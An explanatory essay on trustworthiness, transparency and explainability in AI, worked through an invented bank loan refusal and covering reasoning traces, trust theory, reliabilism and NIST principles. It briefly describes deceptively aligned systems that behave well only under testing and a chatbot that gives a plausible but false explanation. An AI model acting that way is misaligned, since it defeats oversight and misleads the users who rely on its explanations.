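# Trustworthiness and transparency as goals of AI alignment: making an AI system's behaviour explainable to its users

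## What trustworthy, transparent and explainable mean

Trustworthy AI usually means artificial intelligence (AI) systems that people have good reason to rely on. Transparency, which means making information available about how developers built a system, how it works and what it did, is one way to give people that reason. Explainable AI is the branch of research that tries to account for what a system does in terms its users can understand. This aim predates modern machine learning. MYCIN, a research program of the early 1970s that diagnosed bloodstream infections, could report which of its hand-written rules had contributed to a diagnosis. Systems that learn from data have no such list of rules to consult. In the 2010s, public concern about bias in automated credit and sentencing decisions probably added to the demand for explanations.

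A loan refusal, with invented figures, shows how the terms differ. A bank scores applicants with a points system fitted statistically to its past loans. Every applicant starts with 400 points and needs 450. One applicant gains 90 points for her income, loses 15 for her existing debt and loses 60 because she moved house four months ago. Her total is 415, so the bank turns her down. She asks the chatbot in the bank's app why. The chatbot is a language model with no access to the scoring system, and it replies that her debt is too high for her income. She finds this reasonable because she does have a debt, and she starts paying it off.

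Trust is a user's attitude of relying on a system, whether or not the reliance is warranted. Trustworthiness is the property of a system, or of those who run it, that makes relying on it warranted. The applicant trusts the chatbot, because she is spending money based on its answer, but the chatbot is not trustworthy on this question. She may resent and distrust the scoring system, even though it could be trustworthy if it predicts defaults well and treats applicants fairly. The bank could raise her trust with a friendlier chatbot without making either system more trustworthy.

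*Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values* (Khamassi, Nahon and Chatila, 2024) separates trust in a system's technical capacity from trust in its intentions. Nobody needs to attribute intentions to an aircraft's autopilot, which calculates without representing the passengers. A conversational system uses the language people use to discuss right and wrong, and Khamassi and colleagues argue that this tempts users to infer intentions and understanding, as they would with a human adviser. The applicant may well have read the chatbot's reply as candid advice from someone who had looked at her file. Whether a machine can have intentions that merit trust is disputed, and the answer affects what trust in it should rest on.

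Transparency includes disclosures that don't explain an individual decision. A bank could publish the years of lending data behind its points system, the date of the system's last revision and its error rate, and a loan applicant would still not know how she came to have 415 points. Interpretability is narrower than transparency. It is the degree to which a person can follow a model's own workings. The points system is highly interpretable because a clerk can redo the sum by hand. Explainability is the degree to which someone can account for a system's behaviour in terms its user understands.

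Interpretability and explainability often go together, but a system can have one without the other. If one line of the clerk's sum is the logarithm of a figure from a credit bureau, an analyst can follow the model, but the applicant learns nothing from it. If the bank replaces the points system with a model too complicated for any analyst to follow, a technician can still change one entry in her application, run the model again and tell her that she would have got the loan with two years at the same address.

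Authors use "interpretability" and "explainability" differently, and many treat them as synonyms. A 2020 technical report from the standards bodies ISO and IEC ties interpretability to understanding how the underlying technology works, and explainability to understanding how a system reached a given result. That definition of explainability does not mention the user's vocabulary. In research on neural networks, "interpretability" often means specialists' study of a network's internal mechanisms, whether or not users ever learn of the findings. Checking which sense each author means helps when comparing claims about "interpretable" systems.

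An explanation is plausible to the degree that it convinces its reader, and faithful to the degree that it reports what actually produced the output. The chatbot's reply is plausible because it is fluent, the applicant has a debt, and high debt is a common ground for refusing credit. But the reply is false, because cancelling the 15-point deduction for debt would raise her total only to 430, which is still a refusal. Cancelling the deduction for her recent move would raise it to 475, and the bank would lend. A printout of the sum would be faithful, but it might convince her less because she sees no connection between moving house and repaying a loan.

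Because of this mistake, she pays off a debt that was not the reason for the refusal, and if she applies again next month the bank will refuse her again. She also loses the chance to contest the real reason, even if she has good grounds to do so. Rereading the chatbot's answer would not help, because a false explanation can be worded exactly like a true one. To find the error, somebody has to compare the explanation with the system that made the decision.

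### Two kinds of system

The points system is a predictor. It takes one row of a table, in which each column holds a feature such as income or months at the current address, and returns a number or a category. Its makers fit it to past rows whose outcomes they already know, here old loans that customers did or did not repay. In the simplest form the score is a weighted sum:

s = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

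Here b is the starting score, x₁ to xₙ are the applicant's features, and w₁ to wₙ are the weights set by the fitting procedure. Each product is the contribution of one feature, so anyone can see the applicant's −60 for moving house in the formula.

Many predictors are more complex than this. A bank might use several hundred decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no questions ending in a number, and add up the numbers. In such a model, the effect of a recent move can depend on the applicant's income, her age and how long she has held her job. A person can read any single tree and still be unable to follow the total. A model is opaque when its workings are too complex for a person to follow directly, as they are here. Any explanation of its decisions has to be post-hoc, meaning that a separate method or the model itself produces the explanation after the output.

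Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on language models, which generate text. A language model is a neural network, a very large web of simple numerical operations. Its developers train it on a large amount of writing to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. They then train it further to make its answers more useful and less harmful. To answer a question, the model produces one token, adds it to the text so far, and repeats this until the answer is complete. The network contains far too many numbers for anyone to tell how it works by reading them, so a language model is also opaque.

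Unlike the predictor, a language model has no fixed list of columns, so any phrase in the conversation, or any regularity in the training text, may have influenced an answer. It will also produce an explanation on request, which a table of weights cannot do, but it generates that explanation in the same way as any other text. When the chatbot told the applicant about her debt, it was producing a likely reply to her question.

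### What a language model's user gets to see

Many current language models write a passage of working, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. The blog post *what is reasoning*, by a software developer, illustrates this with gpt-oss, a family of models that OpenAI released for others to run themselves. The model writes its working in a scratchpad, which special markers separate from the final answer. A program reads the markers and sends the working to a separate stream. Apart from the markers, the working is the same kind of text as the answer.

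A user may therefore meet three different accounts of an answer:

- the full reasoning trace, as the model wrote it;
- a summary of the trace;
- a self-explanation, which is the model's own account, in words, of why it answered as it did, typically in reply to a later question.

The companies behind three of the best-known assistants do not provide the full reasoning trace. Their developer documentation describes the API, the interface through which other firms' software calls the models, and does not cover what each company's own chat app displays. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, developers can obtain at most a summary of Claude's reasoning, written by a different model from the one that did the reasoning. On recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, developers receive the summary only if they ask for it. Asking the model to include its internal reasoning in the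 answer instead may lead to a refusal. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning of its models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, and supplies a summary only on request. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes the same arrangement for Gemini, and a more recent page in Japanese, Google's *Gemini の思考*, adds that some kinds of reasoning content, such as images, may come without a text summary.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, instead returns the chain of thought in a separate field beside the answer, as its *Thinking Mode* describes. OpenAI makes an exception for gpt-oss. In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, it asks those who host the model through one common type of interface to return the raw chain of thought unless a request excludes it. OpenAI adds that its own hosted models will not offer this for now.

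Access to Claude's reasoning has narrowed. According to Amazon Web Services' *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, while the Claude 4 models return a summary. Anthropic cites preventing misuse as a reason for summarising. OpenAI discards stored reasoning in some cases, such as when a developer switches to another family of models, and says this guards against distillation, which is training one model on another's output.

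How much a summary contains also depends on the product. In *Codex, I miss the reasoning summaries*, a July 2026 thread on OpenAI's forum, a user describes giving the same model the same counterfeit-coin puzzle through Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and through the paid API, asking for a detailed summary both times. Codex returned five headings, such as "Analyzing second weighing outcomes for 12-coin puzzle", while the API returned whole paragraphs. This is one person's test of one prompt, but it shows that a thin summary doesn't necessarily mean the model did little reasoning.

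Readers can easily mistake a summary for the reasoning trace itself. One sample summary from OpenAI, for a question about the capital of France, is written in the first person and mentions wanting to keep the answer brief, so it reads like the model's own working. The trace may leave out what produced the answer, and the summary may leave out or distort part of the trace. A user who never receives the trace cannot check the summary against it.

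None of this would have helped the applicant much. If the bank had built its chatbot on Claude, GPT or Gemini, it could have obtained at most a summary, and she would have seen only what the bank chose to pass on. A full trace from DeepSeek's model would have shown the text leading up to the reply about her debt, but not why she scored 415, because the chatbot never had the score.

### Why alignment research made interpretability a goal

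AI alignment aims to make AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values. *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, groups alignment's objectives under robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality (RICE). A robust system works reliably in unfamiliar or hostile conditions, a controllable one stays open to human direction and intervention, and an ethical one respects human norms and values. An interpretable system, as the survey uses the term, is one whose reasoning people can follow, and the survey is concerned above all with what happens inside neural networks. A summary table in the survey adds that a system's decisions and intentions should be comprehensible and its reasoning "unconcealed and truthful". The survey's term therefore covers much of what faithfulness means, as well as the ability to follow a model's workings.

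The straightforward way to assess an AI system is to give it tasks and grade its behaviour, but this does not show what produced the behaviour. The argument for the goal starts from this weakness. Ji and colleagues argue that a dishonest system may pass such a test, and so may a deceptively aligned one, which pursues some other goal but behaves as its developers wish while they are training or testing it.

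An AI system can perform well for the wrong reasons without being deceptive. Ji and colleagues cite experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player is supposed to collect a coin. When researchers moved the coin from the end of the level, the agent often ignored it and went to the end anyway. Until then, an agent that sought the coin and one that sought the end of the level would have scored the same. The bank's points system could have a similar fault. Perhaps recent movers defaulted in the old data because a large employer had closed and its staff had moved to find work. The system would then look accurate on every past loan but misjudge the next group of people who moved for ordinary reasons.

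Ji and colleagues see two ways to respond. Developers can try to make systems honest, so that their reports about themselves are reliable, or build tools that examine the concepts and mechanisms inside the network. If the tools work, an assessor has evidence that does not depend on the system's reports. The survey makes a stronger case that behavioural tests are insufficient than that inspection can fill the gap, which depends on how accurate the tools turn out to be.

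The survey's second reason, which is closer to the applicant's situation, is that interpretability makes decisions understandable to users and other affected people, and so allows humans to supervise the system. A specialist who has traced a mechanism through a network may have what a safety assessment requires, but the applicant still needs someone to tell her, correctly and in ordinary words, that the recent move decided her case. Ji and colleagues describe all four RICE principles as intermediate objectives in the service of alignment. On that view, an explanation is valuable because of what people can do with it, such as catching a faulty model before it is in use or contesting a refusal.

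## Deciding what trust in a system should rest on

A bank can give people two kinds of reasons to rely on its scoring system. It can explain how the system arrived at a score, or it can show how often the scores have proved right. The bank should decide which of these its users need before it chooses a model or a method of explanation. Philosophers have argued for each, mostly in the context of medicine and science, and they also disagree about whether anyone can trust a machine at all.

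### Trust and reliance

Many philosophers distinguish trust from mere reliance. Durán and Pozzi's *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (2025) surveys this literature and defines trust as reliance plus an "extra factor". A patient relies on a physician who went to medical school and usually gets diagnoses right. She trusts him if she also expects him to act in her interest. If he neglects her, he owes her an apology. A driver whose car won't start may be disappointed, but it would be odd to feel betrayed by the car or to want an apology from it.

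Accounts of trust differ on what the extra factor is. On affective accounts, it is goodwill, as when a friend keeps your secret because she cares about you. On normative accounts, it is an obligation, so she ought to keep the secret and you may blame her if she doesn't. On rational-choice accounts, trust requires only that you calculate, on good evidence, that she will probably keep it. Mark Ryan and Joshua Hatherley both conclude that trust in AI is a conceptual mistake, because an AI system has no goodwill and cannot bear obligations. Ryan adds that the rational-choice account describes mere reliance, and he would replace "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI". Joanna Bryson has the more practical worry that companies will blame the system for harm they are responsible for.

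Defenders of trust in AI have answered in several ways. Georg Starke and colleagues attribute a minimal agency to AI systems, comparing them to a type of Berlin door key that its user cannot remove without locking the door. The key has no mind, but it helps get doors locked. Durán and Pozzi doubt that such minimal agency could carry responsibility. Andrea Ferrario and colleagues say that trust begins when a user stops monitoring a system she has found reliable. But people rely on many things without monitoring them. Philip Nickel proposes that a physician who gives a system part of her authority may expect it to work as it should, and that its developers are obliged to make it do so. Margit Sutrop holds that trust in AI is really trust in the people and institutions behind it. Her view faces a difficulty, because developers cannot always foresee what a system that learns from data will do.

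Much of this dispute is about the word "trust", and a bank can make its decision without settling it. Those who defend trust in AI agree that a system must be reliable in some sense before it makes sense to trust it. Under all of these accounts, the loan applicant still needs a person or an institution to answer for a bad decision, because the system cannot, whatever the evidence about it.

### The case for transparency

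Defenders of transparency hold that people should believe an output only when they can see how the system reached it. Durán (2025), who opposes this view in *Beyond transparency*, states it as two conditions: someone must have shown the user, directly or indirectly, the path that led to the output, and the user must have reason to think the system really took that path.

A user who knows the grounds for a system's decisions can foresee some of its failures. A loan officer who sees that the system deducts 60 points for a recent move can ask which applicants will be scored wrongly as a result, without waiting for a year of bad decisions.

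Knowing the grounds for a decision also helps people contest it. Durán and Pozzi give the example of Mr X, a 23-year-old from Vietnam whom a model classified as having a low income even though he had $14,000 in capital gains. Only 2.1 per cent of people with gains above $10,000 had low incomes, so he might well have suspected that his origin had counted against him. A method by Datta, Sen and Zick, which measures how much each input influenced an output, attributed the result mainly to his marital status, relationship and education. If the measurement is right, he knows which grounds to dispute.

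Explanations also help people assign responsibility. A structural engineer can tell a client which features of a bridge the loads required and which the engineer chose, so the client can hold the engineer accountable for an avoidable mistake.

These benefits depend on the explanation being correct. If a second program explains the first, users need a reason to believe the second, and adding a third would raise the same problem. Durán and Pozzi call this transparency regress. It doesn't arise for the bank's points system, because a clerk can redo the sum. For an opaque model, developers can stop the regress by testing the explanation program on models whose workings they already know. But then users trust the explanation because of the program's record of reliability, which is the kind of evidence transparency was supposed to replace.

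A clear and correct explanation can also come from a system that nobody should believe. In 2016, the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to sort faces into criminal and non-criminal. It scored 0.954 on a common measure of how well a classifier separates two groups. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Durán reads the result as being right about 95 per cent of the time, but the measure is not the percentage of correct answers. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which they took as evidence that the first result was not due to overfitting.

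The network relied on traits such as the curvature of the mouth and the distance between the eyes. A judge who understood this perfectly would still have no reason to think that the person in a photograph had committed a crime. Durán concludes that seeing how an algorithm produced an output does not justify believing it. This seems right, but the example also shows that an explanation can expose bad grounds for an answer even when it cannot establish that the answer is true. Learning that the network relies on the shape of the mouth is enough to make most people reject it, and Durán grants in a footnote that a defender of explanations could reply along these lines.

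### The case for a record of reliability

Computational reliabilism is the view that a person may believe an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, whether or not she can follow how it works. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek set it out for computer simulations in *Grounds for trust* (2019), adapting the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified when it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. They illustrate this with an espresso machine. A reliable machine that makes a good cup today will probably make another tomorrow, while an unreliable one makes a good cup only by luck.

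Durán has since extended the theory to machine learning. He calls an algorithm reliable if it would usually give true outputs over an appropriate range of cases, if those cases arose, which is not the same as having a good track record. Nobody can observe this tendency directly, so he looks for signs of it, which he calls reliability indicators. Some are technical, such as how developers collected the data and validated the model. Others concern whether the system fits accepted knowledge in its field and whether its outputs have stood up to debate among people outside the team.

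Durán and Pozzi illustrate this with BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data and literature. Researchers used it to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for Covid-19. Other scientists warned that the drug might increase herpes infections in certain patients, and the team became more cautious about recommending it for those patients. On this view, debate among scientists is part of what justifies relying on the system's output. By contrast, the face classifier scores well on technical measures, but no accepted science connects mouth shape with crime.

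The philosopher Alex John London reaches a similar conclusion from medical practice. He argues that structural engineers can explain their decisions well because they know nearly all the causes that determine whether a bridge will stand. Doctors seldom know that much about the body. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, though why it works remains uncertain.

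Treatments based on plausible theories have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed otherwise. In a trial of high-dose beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, people at high risk of lung cancer developed more cancer if they took the supplements. London concludes that careful testing should count for more than explanation where knowledge of causes is patchy. A blanket preference for simpler but less accurate models could lead to patients' deaths.

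London doesn't claim that accuracy is enough, and wants regulators to restrict each system to specific tasks for which tests have established its accuracy. Developers should compare it with current practice in trials that measure outcomes patients care about, and somebody should keep auditing it afterwards.

London applies the same standard to a well-known model that ranked pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. Hospitals were sending people with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra care kept them alive. Critics see the case as proof that people must be able to understand how a model makes its predictions. London replies that the ranking correctly forecast deaths under standard care and was misleading only for deciding who needed care, so developers should test a model for the exact decision it will inform. That is sound advice, but someone had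 to notice how the model treated asthma to find the mismatch. An ordinary accuracy test on past patients would not have revealed it, because the same extra care had affected their outcomes.

The comparison with drugs also suits diagnosis better than lending. Scientists had yet to discover how aspirin relieves pain in the body, whereas the reason the bank refused the applicant lies in its own procedure. Her claim to an explanation doesn't depend on how well anyone understands the causes of default.

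### When a good record is not enough

A system's record of reliability covers many cases, but a user has to decide whether to trust it in a particular one. Durán and Pozzi imagine a system that usually agrees with oncologists but classifies one patient with cancer as healthy. Under computational reliabilism, the system still counts as reliable, yet the physicians who use it are left wondering whether they may continue to use it. There may also be few reliability indicators, and each one then has an outsized effect on whether the system is judged reliable.

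Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, considers a case where a specialist recommends one treatment and an opaque system recommends another. Reliabilism implies following whichever is more reliable. But the system might outperform doctors across the whole population yet do worse at one hospital, or among patients with a particular disease, and it is not obvious which comparison should count. A human colleague could at least answer questions about her reasons. An explanation of the system's output might settle some of these disagreements, for instance by showing that the system had no information about the patient's kidney disease.

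Unfamiliar inputs are harder still. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) describes a model that researchers trained on about a million galaxies from 2,000 simulated universes. It could predict the overall density of matter in the universe to within about 10 per cent from data on a single galaxy. However, a model trained on galaxies from one family of simulations failed on galaxies from another, and vice versa. Because the network was opaque, researchers could not easily tell which part of what it had learned failed to carry over.

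Doboszewski and Elder nevertheless defend using opaque methods in astronomy under certain conditions. The training data should cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities, and researchers should track the biases their design choices introduce. They should also test a method in a domain that other methods have already explored before using it to make discoveries. Doboszewski and Elder see little need for explanations where independent methods can check the results. They would not rely on a discovery that came mainly from machine learning unless there were independent evidence or a separate argument for reliability.

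A bank can satisfy these conditions only in part. It learns whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the people it refused would have. A recession may also bring in applicants unlike any in its records. The conditions are harder to satisfy for a general-purpose chatbot, because people ask it about almost anything. A good record on questions about opening hours and interest rates is no evidence that the bank's chatbot knew why the applicant scored 415.

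### When the model is updated

A lithium tablet contains the same substance that doctors tested decades ago, but developers may replace a predictor several times a year, often with good reason. Hatherley describes dataset shift, in which a system performs worse because the data it receives no longer resemble its training data. For example, a hospital may change its record-keeping software, or news of a celebrity's diagnosis may lead many more people to ask about a rare disease. Retraining the model on newer data can restore its accuracy, but it can also change answers that were fine before, because even reordering the training data can produce a substantially different model.

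Suppose a doctor enters a patient's details into a system and receives a diagnosis. After an update, she enters identical details for another patient and receives a different one. Hatherley uses the term "update opacity" for cases where even experts who inspect the system cannot explain why the two versions disagree. The newer diagnosis is not necessarily better. Users learn from experience when to accept or overrule a system's output, and an update can make that experience misleading. Hatherley cites Bansal and colleagues, who found that the joint performance of people and a model dropped sharply after an update and recovered as users adjusted.

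Bansal and colleagues measure the problem with a compatibility score:

C = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version gets right

Suppose the old version of a lending model is right on 900 of 1,000 test loans and the new version on 930. If both are right on 855 of the loans, C is 855 ÷ 900, or 0.95. Accuracy has risen by three percentage points, yet the new version is wrong on 45 loans that the old one judged correctly. A loan officer who has learned to accept the system's answers on loans like those will now accept mistakes.

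A new accuracy test would confirm the overall improvement but would not show the officer which answers had changed. An ordinary explanation would not help her either, since it covers only the current version. Hatherley suggests explanations that compare two versions, and "update cards" that describe what has changed. Both could overload users, and developers could hardly keep up such cards for a system that changes every other day. A record of reliability therefore applies to only one version of a system. After an update, the developer has to test the new version and compare its errors with the old one's before users can rely on the record again.

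### Lists of trustworthy properties

Official guidance tends to ask for explanation and reliability together, along with much else. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its *AI Risk Management Framework* of 2023, lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI:

- valid and reliable;
- safe;
- secure and resilient;
- accountable and transparent;
- explainable and interpretable;
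- privacy-enhanced;
- fair, with harmful bias managed.

An expert group set up by the European Commission had published a different list of seven in 2019, including human oversight and environmental well-being. Such lists are useful for spotting something a developer has forgotten, but less so when two items conflict. NIST acknowledges that an organisation may have to trade accuracy against interpretability, and leaves the balance to be decided in context.

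Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp object that these lists include no explanation of why their items belong, which makes it hard to tell whether an item is missing or whether it applies to an unusual kind of system. They argue that an AI system is trustworthy to the degree that it is disposed to meet the obligations that come with its function. A system can get its function from what its designers intended it to do, or from something useful that earlier systems of its kind did, which led people to keep making them. If the two conflict, past usefulness takes precedence. A cancer-detection system that cannot recognise simple tumours is therefore untrustworthy even if it works exactly as designed, because people keep such systems to find tumours.

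On this account, explainability belongs on the list only for some systems. Simion and Kelp think that a credit-scoring system must be explainable because applicants need to know why the bank rejected them in order to improve their chances. A diagnostic system can be trustworthy even if patients could not follow an explanation of how it works. The account does supply the missing reason, but credit scoring is an awkward example for it. Banks presumably keep scoring systems because they predict defaults cheaply, and a system could do that without being explainable. The applicant's claim to an explanation seems to come from the bank's obligations to her, not from the system's function.

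### A rule for deciding

Whether users need an explanation depends on how they will use the output. If they will act on it but can't check it, they need results from tests of the system's current version on the same task and on cases like their own. They also need an explanation if they have to contest the output, change their own circumstances in response to it, or judge whether a case is too unusual for the test results to apply. An explanation is enough by itself only when checking it shows whether the output is correct.

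| Use | What users need | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting a large catalogue of galaxy images, with samples checked by another method | Test results | Independent checks catch errors, and no one has a claim to reasons |
| A proof or calculation that the reader can check line by line | Explanation | Checking the steps settles whether the answer is right |
| A treatment recommendation that contradicts the doctor's | Both | The doctor has to weigh the system's general record against this patient's case |
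| A loan refusal | Both | The bank needs accurate scores, and the applicant needs grounds to contest or act on |

Medicine offers some support for allowing tools backed only by test results. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act autonomously, but not against every medical tool that lacks an explanation. The law may require an explanation where this rule would not. Only experiments can show whether a given explanation improves users' judgement. If a use calls for both kinds of evidence and the developer can supply only test results, the system can still advise, but the decision should stay with a person who can give reasons for it and answer for the outcome.

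## Setting the requirement: what must be explained, and to whom

A bank that has decided to explain its refusals still has to decide what to tell people. Prégent and Grinbaum (2026), in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, point out that an engineer who accepts that transparency matters still doesn't know what to disclose, to whom or under what conditions. A requirement to "be transparent" is also hard to fail, because almost any disclosure counts towards it. To write a testable requirement, the bank has to name a reader, the reader's question, and what the reader should be able to do with the answer.

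### The question people are asking

The loan applicant asks why the bank refused her. A complete answer would cover her income, debt and address, the starting score, the threshold, the bank's old loans and whatever made earlier borrowers default, but hardly anyone wants all that. Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) surveyed over 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other, and drew four lessons for AI.

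People ask why one thing happened instead of another, though they often leave the alternative unstated. In Miller's example, a program labels a picture as a spider. Someone who wonders why it didn't choose "beetle" needs to hear only that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six, while someone who wonders about "octopus" needs to hear that the program classifies only arthropods.

Knowing the alternative makes the explainer's job easier. *Explainable AI* (2017) cites Lipton's argument that the explainer only has to understand the difference between the two cases and can ignore the causes they share. If the applicant asks why the bank lent to a colleague with the same income and debt but not to her, the explanation only needs to mention her recent move.

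Miller's next lesson is that people expect one or two causes, which somebody has to select. He gives an informal version of a definition by the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, on which a set of facts caused an event if it meets three conditions:

- the facts and the event are both real;
- if the facts had been different in some way, the event would not have happened;
- the set contains nothing irrelevant.

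The applicant's move meets all three conditions, because the bank would have lent to her without the points deducted for it. Her debt fails the second condition, because the bank would have refused her even if she had no debt. The debt and the move together fail the third. Her income also meets all three conditions, because it earned her 90 points and an income worth 125 would have taken her to the 450 she needed. The definition therefore rules out the chatbot's answer but leaves at least two correct ones. People choose among causes partly by how unusual, recent and controllable they are, and the move is probably more unusual and recent than her income.

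Miller also finds that people are dissatisfied with a statistical generalisation unless they learn its cause. A bank that derives its points from statistics can correctly tell the applicant that the deduction caused her refusal, but it may not know why recent movers default more often. Finally, Miller describes explaining as a social act in which the explainer takes account of what the listener already believes. The same refusal therefore needs a different explanation for each reader.

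### One refusal, four readers

Suppose the bank deducts the 60 points from anyone who has moved in the past twelve months. The applicant moved four months ago. All the figures below are invented. Her letter could read:

> We refused your loan because you moved house less than a year ago. This took 60 points off your score. You scored 415 and needed 450. Without the deduction, you would have scored 475. Paying off your debt would not have changed our decision. If the date we hold for your move is wrong, or you want a member of staff to review your case, you can call us.

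The letter answers the question she probably has and corrects the belief the chatbot gave her. The bank could add that the deduction will end in eight months, but it would have to warn her that it may have changed the system by then.

The loan officer has to decide whether to let the refusal stand:

> The score is 415, below the threshold of 450. It starts at 400, gains 90 for income, and loses 15 for debt and 60 for a recent move. The move date comes from a credit bureau and nobody has confirmed it. We have not tested the system on people whose employers relocated them, so those cases should go to manual review.

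An auditor is less interested in this applicant than in everyone the deduction affects. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom Miller cites, separates two meanings of "why": how something came about, and what it is for. The auditor needs both. Ganapini (2021), in *Transparency as design publicity*, summarises a proposal by Michele Loi, Andrea Ferrario and Eleonora Viganò that developers should disclose a system's goal, how they translated that goal into mathematics, and the tests and data they used to check its performance. They should also disclose which values they built in and what they traded off. The bank's report might read:

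> The system predicts whether a borrower will miss three payments within two years. In past loans, 9 per cent of recent movers did so, compared with 4 per cent of other borrowers. Last year the deduction turned 300 approvals into refusals. People under 30 made up a quarter of all applicants but 60 per cent of those 300. We kept the deduction because removing it raised predicted losses.

The developer wants to reproduce the score and find any fault behind it:

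> Model version 3.2 was fitted to loans from 2019 to 2023. The input was four months at address. Rerunning the stored version gives 415. The 60-point weight is based on 800 recent movers, of whom 500 lived in one town where a large employer had closed.

The developer's note exposes a possible fault in the model that none of the other accounts would reveal. Yet it would be of little use to the applicant in that form. Each account needs its own test:

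| Reader | Question | Test of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Why did the bank refuse me instead of lending to me? | She can name a change that would reverse the decision, and the system does reverse it when someone makes that change |
| Loan officer | Should this refusal stand? | The officer refers cases the bank has not tested the system on, and leaves the others alone |
| Auditor | What is the deduction for, and whom does it affect? | An outsider can recompute the figures from the bank's records |
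| Developer | Why did this version give this score? | The stored version and inputs give the same score again |

### NIST's four principles

The most widely applicable checklist for such requirements comes from NIST. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, propose four principles for any system that its developers intend, or the law requires, to be explainable:

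- Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- Meaningful: the intended readers can understand the explanation.
- Explanation accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects the reason for the output or the process behind it.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

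The bank's chatbot met the first two, since it gave the applicant a reason and she understood it. It failed on explanation accuracy, which is close to what other researchers call faithfulness, because the debt it cited did not decide her case. It also failed on knowledge limits, because it had no access to her score and should have told her so. Phillips and colleagues illustrate this last requirement with a program that identifies birds. If the program is given a picture of an apple, it should report that it found no bird. If the picture shows a bird too blurred to identify, it should say so instead of guessing.

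The accuracy of an explanation is separate from the accuracy of the decision it explains. A bank might rightly refuse a loan to someone who would have defaulted but give her a false reason, or it might refuse a loan by mistake and truthfully explain why.

The principles can also conflict. A detailed account may be accurate but incomprehensible to most readers, while a short one leaves things out. A tornado warning rightly omits the meteorology because people have to act quickly. Phillips and colleagues therefore let the acceptable level of detail vary with the reader. The applicant's letter can omit the points she earned for income, because the omission doesn't mislead her about what decided the case. But naming her debt as the reason would be wrong at any level of detail.

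NIST does not set thresholds, so the bank has to decide what share of applicants must understand the letter and how confident the system must be before it scores someone. The bank also has to consider what its explanations reveal. Phillips and colleagues warn that someone who combines several explanations could uncover proprietary details. For example, applicants who compared their letters could reconstruct much of the bank's points table.

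### What users say they want

A bank could ask people what they want from an explanation before it sets these thresholds. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 150 people in the United States about three imaginary AI systems, asking them to assume that all three were equally accurate. The first system cannot accurately report how it reached its output. The second reports this accurately, but its reasoning can feel foreign to human ways of thinking. The third also reports it accurately, and its designers intend it to reason as a thoughtful, informed person would.

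Most respondents (86.6 per cent) said they could imagine a scenario in which they would prefer the human-like system, but a single imaginable case was enough for a yes. The answers about particular uses are more informative. A statistically significant majority preferred the human-like system in 5 of 16 domains, including moral advice, medical allocation, bail and military targeting. People were least likely to have a preference when the task was predicting the weather or scheduling meetings. The descriptions may have influenced the answers, since "thoughtful" and "informed" are more attractive words than "foreign".

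Keswani and colleagues asked in more detail about self-driving cars and the allocation of donated kidneys. Over a quarter of participants considered it essential that the system decide as they would, given enough time and information. More than half rated truthful explanations, easily understood explanations and a way to adjust the system's reasoning as essential or very desirable. Participants also ranked versions of the three systems that differed in how easy they were to understand and modify. Their top three choices were all easy to understand, and the third used machine-like reasoning. Ease of understanding may therefore matter at least as much as whether a system thinks as they do.

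Professionals who build AI systems want other things from transparency. Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026), in *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, interviewed 13 people at one large technology company who build and use multi-agent systems, in which several language models divide a task and pass work to each other. Eight had technical jobs, and the other five had roles such as product manager or designer. One developer wanted to see what information each agent had at every moment, because an error could enter there. Another participant wanted users to learn what a tool could not do. A third had tried showing users the system's own confidence estimate so they could judge how far to trust a reply.

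Naik and colleagues distinguish transparency for developers, for users and for governance, which covers regulators and others who hold an organisation to account. They warn that the three can conflict. Detail that helps a developer may confuse a user, and a summary simple enough for a user may omit what an auditor needs.

The "catch-22" in their title is that a company will not build a multi-agent system into its business for the long term unless it can see what the system is doing, but when first considering the system, it cares more about proof that it works than about transparency. The demand for transparency therefore tends to come after people already depend on the system. Only one of the 13 participants described this catch-22, although another said that developers usually start thinking about transparency when something goes wrong.

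If they are right, waiting for users to ask before setting the requirement is risky, because the system may not have kept the logs needed to answer them. Logging everything has drawbacks too. Prégent and Grinbaum note that audit logs improve accountability but create privacy risks.

### An experiment with delivery riders

What people ask for can differ from what changes their response, so experiments are a useful check. Yang, Lu and Cooke (2026), in *Demystifying AI for the Workforce*, tested explanations on 1,107 gig workers. The workers were riders for a large food delivery platform in China, according to the Journal of Management Studies' *When AI Becomes Your Boss*, a summary by the same researchers.

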